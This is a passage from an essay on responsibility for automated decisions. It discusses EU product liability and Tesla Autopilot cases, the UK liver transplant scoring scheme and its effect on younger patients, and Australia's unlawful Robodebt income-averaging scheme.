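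The European Union still requires a defect but has made defects easier to prove. Its new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider the product's ability to keep learning after its release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Matthias's lift manufacturer could therefore owe compensation for an injury even if nobody could have predicted what the lift did. The directive allows a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, but member states may restrict this defence.

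This directive also makes it risky for a company to withhold its reasons. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Electrek reports that in the *Benavides* case, Tesla denied having certain data from the crash, and that the judge sanctioned the company after an outside researcher retrieved it.

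The Product Liability Directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it does not help someone whom software unfairly rejects for a job. The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped people bring claims based on fault, including some claims over unfair rejections. It would have given them access to evidence and let courts presume a link between a company's fault and what its system did. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, opposed the decision. In a 2025 study for the Parliament, the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini went further than the proposal and recommended strict liability for high-risk AI systems.

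### Why liability is a poor guide to blame

For the same conduct, a finding that Tesla was 33% responsible for the Key Largo crash could have made it liable for a third of the loss, all of it or none of it, depending on who was injured and which law applied. Most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, according to Marquette University Law School. If McGee had been injured and a jury had divided responsibility the same way, he would have recovered nothing in most states, because he was more at fault than Tesla. Under the EU directive, a third party's contribution does not reduce what a manufacturer owes a victim. On the same findings, Tesla would have owed the bystanders' whole loss and could then have tried to recover part of it from the driver.

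The amount depends on such rules because liability is meant to give companies a reason to make safer products, compensate victims and spread losses that would ruin one person. It can therefore make sense to charge a party that did nothing wrong. A company that sets the best available gap and pays for every remaining collision resembles a person who pays an insurance premium, and Honoré's point about winnings and losses is a further reason to think this fair. Neither reason implies that the company is to blame.

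A company that deserves blame can also escape liability, because a victim usually has to show that the defect more likely than not caused her injury. Suppose a careless setting leads to 30 collisions a year, and a better one would have prevented 12 of them. Each victim then has a 40% chance of being one of the 12. Unless the car's records reveal more about her crash, she can't show that the better setting would probably have prevented it, so all 30 lose and the company pays nothing. If the better setting would have prevented 18 collisions, each victim's chance is 60%, and the company may have to pay all 30, even though its carelessness differs only in degree from the first case.

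Punitive damages are closer to a judgment of blame, since their purpose is to punish. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that the award against Tesla has no legal basis because the jury held the driver mainly responsible. This does not follow as a moral argument, because a party with a small share in causing a crash may still have acted outrageously. Whether Tesla deserved punishment depends on what it knew and what it could easily have changed. The evidence that it had received an official recommendation to restrict Autopilot, and could have followed it, therefore matters more than its 33% share of responsibility.

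Complying with the law is not a complete moral defence either. Borenstein, Herkert and Miller (2017) note in *Self-Driving Cars* that the Ford Pinto's engineers met the collision standards of their day, and that standards for self-driving cars have been slow to appear. They apply a rule, which Miller helped to develop, that people who design or deploy a computing system are morally responsible for its foreseeable effects and share that responsibility with others who knowingly use it. Foreseeable effects include misuse. A designer who intends drivers to watch the road can still foresee that many won't, as Tesla could after years of distracted-driving crashes.

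A lawsuit can nevertheless do more for answerability than a system that only compensates people. The *Benavides* trial made Tesla explain its decisions in public and let jurors compare its marketing with what Autopilot did. Under Abraham and Rabin's fund, an injured cyclist would get money without a trial, but she might never find out why the car left her so little room. Lawmakers can provide for explanations separately, as Britain's 2024 Act does by creating inspectors who investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to reduce future risks, not to establish blame or liability.

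## Programmed decisions in public services

It matters a great deal who sets a public agency's policy, and whether anyone authorised them to do so, because people can't choose a different agency to assess their benefits or allocate donor livers. People who dislike how a company programs its cars to drive around cyclists can at least buy from a rival.

### From front-line officials to system designers

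Bovens and Zouridis (2002) argue in *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* that automation moves discretion, the freedom to decide within the rules, from the officials who deal with the public to the people who design an agency's computer systems. They describe three stages. In a street-level bureaucracy, officials meet applicants and judge each case. In a screen-level bureaucracy, officials mostly enter data into a program that proposes or makes the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the program handles routine cases from start to finish, and an official looks at a case only if somebody objects.

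Their evidence comes from two Dutch services. Officials who awarded student grants once had so much freedom that they could give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for an education. The department began using computers in the mid-1960s, and by the early 1980s its officers did little more than accept or reject the computer's proposals. After a detailed new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided.

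The other service was the enforcement of traffic rules. Until 1990, a police officer who stopped a speeding driver could let him off with a warning, and a prosecutor or judge could later consider why he had been speeding. Under the new system, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends out a fixed fine. Prosecutors had been able to reduce a fine if a traffic sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

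In both services, much of the discretion went to the legislature, which wrote more detailed rules and fixed the fines. This fits the view that earlier policies may already have settled who bears which risk. The remaining discretion went to the designers, who had to turn vague legal terms into exact definitions. They could get this wrong, as when an administrative court rejected how they had programmed the rules on students' travel expenses.

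Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large agencies that apply detailed law to thousands of similar cases, and two examples cannot show how common the change is even among those agencies. They acknowledge an advantage of the new systems, which is that a program's decision does not depend on irrelevant details such as whether an official saw a student arrive by car. But the program also cannot take into account any relevant circumstance that its designers left out.

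Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) explain in *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms* that designers have to think about the general case, while the people who make the decisions know the exceptions from experience. Each side may assume that the other is handling a difficult case. If an agency then removes the experienced officials, nobody handles it.

### Donor livers in the United Kingdom

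Before 2018, British transplant centres received livers from their own geographic zones and chose among their patients by estimated need, according to *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who developed the present scheme. Since March 2018, a computer has ranked most adult patients on a single national list whenever a liver comes from a brain-dead donor. Livers from donors whose hearts had stopped still go to individual centres, where doctors choose the patient.

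Any ranking of patients for a liver transplant needs an aim. The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three that the health service considered. A scheme based on need gives the liver to the patient likely to die soonest without it, one based on utility to the patient likely to live longest with it, and one based on benefit to the patient whose life it would extend the most. Under these aims, the liver could go to three different patients, and medical facts cannot settle which of them should get it.

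NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), the official policy of the public body that runs the scheme, records that a working group made the choice. In November 2013 the group set out to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later it recommended allocating livers by benefit.

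For each liver, the program calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every eligible patient:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant.

The program currently scores each patient using 16 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and 6 about the donor. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The score does not suit some conditions, such as intractable itching, so the program randomly reserves about 10% of the livers for patients with those conditions and ranks these patients by waiting time. That percentage matches their share of new patients, which is one defensible way to divide livers between the two groups but not the only one.

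The score counts survival only over the next five years. The invented figures below show how this affects two patients, assuming for simplicity that their doctors know exactly how long each would live.

| | Younger patient | Older patient |
|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 4 years | 2 years |
| Survival with a transplant | 35 years | 15 years |
| Gain over a lifetime | 31 years | 13 years |
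| Gain within five years | 1 year | 3 years |

The younger patient gains more than twice as much as the older one over a lifetime, but the older patient gains three times as much within five years and gets the liver.

This result is not obviously wrong, because the older patient will die in two years without a transplant, while the younger one can wait for another liver. If one comes in time, both may live. A score that counted whole lifetimes would favour young patients even when they could safely wait. But new older patients keep joining the list, so the younger patient may be passed over every time. This is therefore another system that can burden the same people repeatedly.

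The designers do not seem to have chosen five years for any such reason. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, quote the designers' explanation that "data were readily available" for that period and not for a longer one. The limit also means that the first term in the formula hardly varies, because most groups of patients can expect to live for about 4.5 of the five years after a transplant. The ranking therefore depends almost entirely on how soon patients would die without a transplant, so the score mostly measures need, although the working group had recommended benefit.

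### How people discovered the problem

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the health service through official channels that a five-year cap would understate what younger patients gain from a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues do not know why the designers left the cap in place, but suggest that the designers may not have realised how severe its effect would be. A 2024 paper about the scheme discusses the cap as a limitation but does not mention its effect on younger patients.

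Outside researchers found another fault by testing the score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023), in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, criticised its lack of transparency. The score predicted that a patient with liver cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. As a result, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score in the first three years. The designers had fitted separate statistical models to patients with and without cancer, so the problem was hard to see without comparing both models' predictions for the same patient.

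The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She learned of the score by accident, and her liver doctors knew little about it. When she asked the health service to explain, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She then found an online calculator built by the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team, entered her details and saw how much her age counted against her. Doctors could not override the score, and she had no way to appeal. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority no matter how ill they were.

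A 2024 study by Attia and co-authors supported this. They modelled the scores and found that some older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list would outrank many younger patients with severe disease.

### What the health service changed

The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reports that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that it had to make difficult decisions and that the system was saving lives.

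The evidence for that defence is mixed. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies show the scheme saves more lives than the one it replaced, though they suspect that a single national list explains part of the improvement. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 10% to 11% of patients before the scheme died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the figure has varied from year to year between 6% and 12%.

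The health service updated the score in October 2022, partly to correct the disadvantage to cancer patients, and in May 2023 it stopped counting whether some patients were in hospital. It then began a full review. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient groups asked for independent checks on the calculation, a longer time horizon and some weight for quality of life. One patient who had waited more than three years wrote, "I wasn't living; I was existing," an experience that a score counting only survival leaves out.

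The draft review went a long way towards meeting these requests. In *NLOS*, its response of September 2025, the charity PSC Support welcomes recommendations that the new score should not use age without adjustment, that patients should have an appeals process and that people should be able to calculate their own scores. The charity also complains that the health service had failed for over five years to implement changes it had agreed to. Manas (2025) reports in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review committee finished its work by December 2025 and that the new scheme moved into an implementation phase. One of the two people leading that phase is Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 criticism of the score.

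### Responsibility for the liver score

The working group chose benefit openly and deliberately, so it is answerable for that choice. But the designers treated the time horizon as a question about data, which might have excused them until 2015. After the patient group's warning, they knew or should have known that the horizon affected who would get a liver, and running the score on imaginary patients of different ages would have shown by how much. They may deserve some blame for not doing this or not acting on the result, although Narayanan and colleagues stress that the designers built the system with care and were trying to save lives.

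For years, nobody gave patients like Meredith a proper answer. Her doctors could not explain the score, and the health service thought she could not follow an explanation. When she used a calculator, she understood the part that mattered to her within minutes.

It is harder to say whether the earlier decisions were fairer. A patient's chances used to depend partly on where she lived, which few people would defend. Narayanan and colleagues write that individual doctors traditionally made transplant decisions without much formal reasoning or accountability. The score made unfair patterns easier to produce, but it also made them easier to find. If the doctors had favoured younger or older patients, nobody could have shown it by entering a patient's details into a calculator.

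Discretion was also useful in a way that the designers did not account for. PSC Support calls the livers that centres still allocate themselves "a lifeline" for some of its members, because doctors can use them to help patients whom the score disadvantages. The charity wants centres to keep allocating these livers until a revised scheme has proved fair.

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Robodebt was a much cruder system, and its designers had far less excuse. Australia's welfare department had long checked the income that people reported while on benefits against their tax records. It found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, but its officers could investigate only about 20,000. They asked the person for payslips and, if necessary, contacted the employer.

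From 2016 the department automated most of this work and, at the peak, started about 20,000 cases a week. It sent people letters asking them to explain a discrepancy, sometimes about jobs they had left years earlier. If someone did not reply or could not find the payslips, the program divided their annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every fortnight. Officers no longer checked the result before the department demanded the money.

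Suppose that a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. The program divides her $26,000 by 26 and concludes that she was earning $1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 (simplified figures), the program thinks she should have received

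500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $50.

It therefore calculates a debt of $450 for each of the 13 fortnights, $5,850 in total, when she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work or have just lost a job.

The value choice was who should bear the burden when the department did not know what somebody had earned in a given fortnight. The department could write off the possible debt, pay an officer to find out, or make the recipient prove she owed nothing. Under Robodebt, it did the last of these, and the people who had to find their payslips were often poor or ill.

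It was also unlawful. Australian law based these benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, which an annual average cannot establish. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, and stopped relying on averages alone. In 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action and found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government cancelled the debts, refunded the money and paid a further A$112 million under the settlement.

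### Whom the Royal Commission held responsible

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report. It traced the decisions to named ministers and senior officials, and did not conclude that the use of a computer or the size of the bureaucracy left no one responsible.

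Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. An early briefing to Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, said the scheme would need new legislation, but the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 said it would not. The Commission found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled by not asking why the advice had changed. It also found that Kathryn Campbell, head of the department that ran the scheme, had known the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. Morrison rejected the findings about him.

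The warnings continued once the scheme was running. From 2017, members of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals ruled that averages could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so no court had to decide the question publicly. The department kept using averages for other people. In 2018 an outside law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

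Accountability came slowly. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct 97 times in all. In June 2024 the National Anti-Corruption Commission declined to investigate six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, but it reversed that decision in February 2025. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay the scheme's victims another A$475 million.

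The programmers played a small part in Robodebt. Bovens and Zouridis's claim that power passes to system designers is right about Robodebt only if "designers" includes the officials and ministers who decided what the system would do. They had legal advice and years of complaints, so they either knew what the averaging did or had ample opportunity to find out.

Under the older process, officers sometimes used averages too, and they did not examine most discrepancies, so some people kept money they were not entitled to. But officers normally tried to find out what a person had earned before deciding that she owed anything. The human decisions were fairer in that respect, and the officials who automated them removed this step.

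### Who may settle a public value choice

Unelected doctors and statisticians designed the liver scheme. One can defend leaving such choices to them because they understand the disease, can revise a policy without waiting for parliament, and are less exposed to lobbying. But on 2 December 2026, after pressure from doctors and families, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that children would get much higher priority for suitable adult hearts, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Children had been waiting five times longer than adults, so the change may well be right, but patients with fewer organised supporters might not have won it.

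However, expertise about survival is not enough to decide how to compare 31 years for one patient with 13 for another who will die sooner. Narayanan and colleagues accept that maximising total benefit may be a reasonable aim for a health service, but only if the public adopts it through a democratic process. They think automation favours this aim because total benefit is easier to calculate than considerations such as whether a patient was born with the disease, and that this is a poor reason to favour it.

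Bovens and Zouridis similarly argue that turning a law into software is a form of legislation. They propose three safeguards that could have helped Meredith: parliament would review the translation, agencies would publish their decision rules, and citizens could ask a person to consider special circumstances.

Robodebt shows that a democratic mandate is not enough to authorise a value choice. Elected ministers approved the scheme, but Cabinet did not know that it needed a change in the law, and parliament never voted on one. Ministers can authorise such a choice only within the law, and their approval means little if officials have hidden the choice from them.

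Legislators cannot vote on every setting, and some settings look technical until someone examines their effects, as the five-year horizon did. Designers can check by running the system with several plausible settings and seeing who gains and who loses. If counting ten years of survival instead of five would barely change which patients get livers, the designers can reasonably decide. If it would move hundreds of livers from one age group to another, they should show the results to a publicly accountable body and publish them.

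Designers who skip this step are answerable both for the choice and for making it without authority. Reporting the choice to a superior may not be enough. The government lawyers who questioned averaging in 2014 reported the problem, but their advice stayed inside the government, and the people who received the debt notices could not have known about it.
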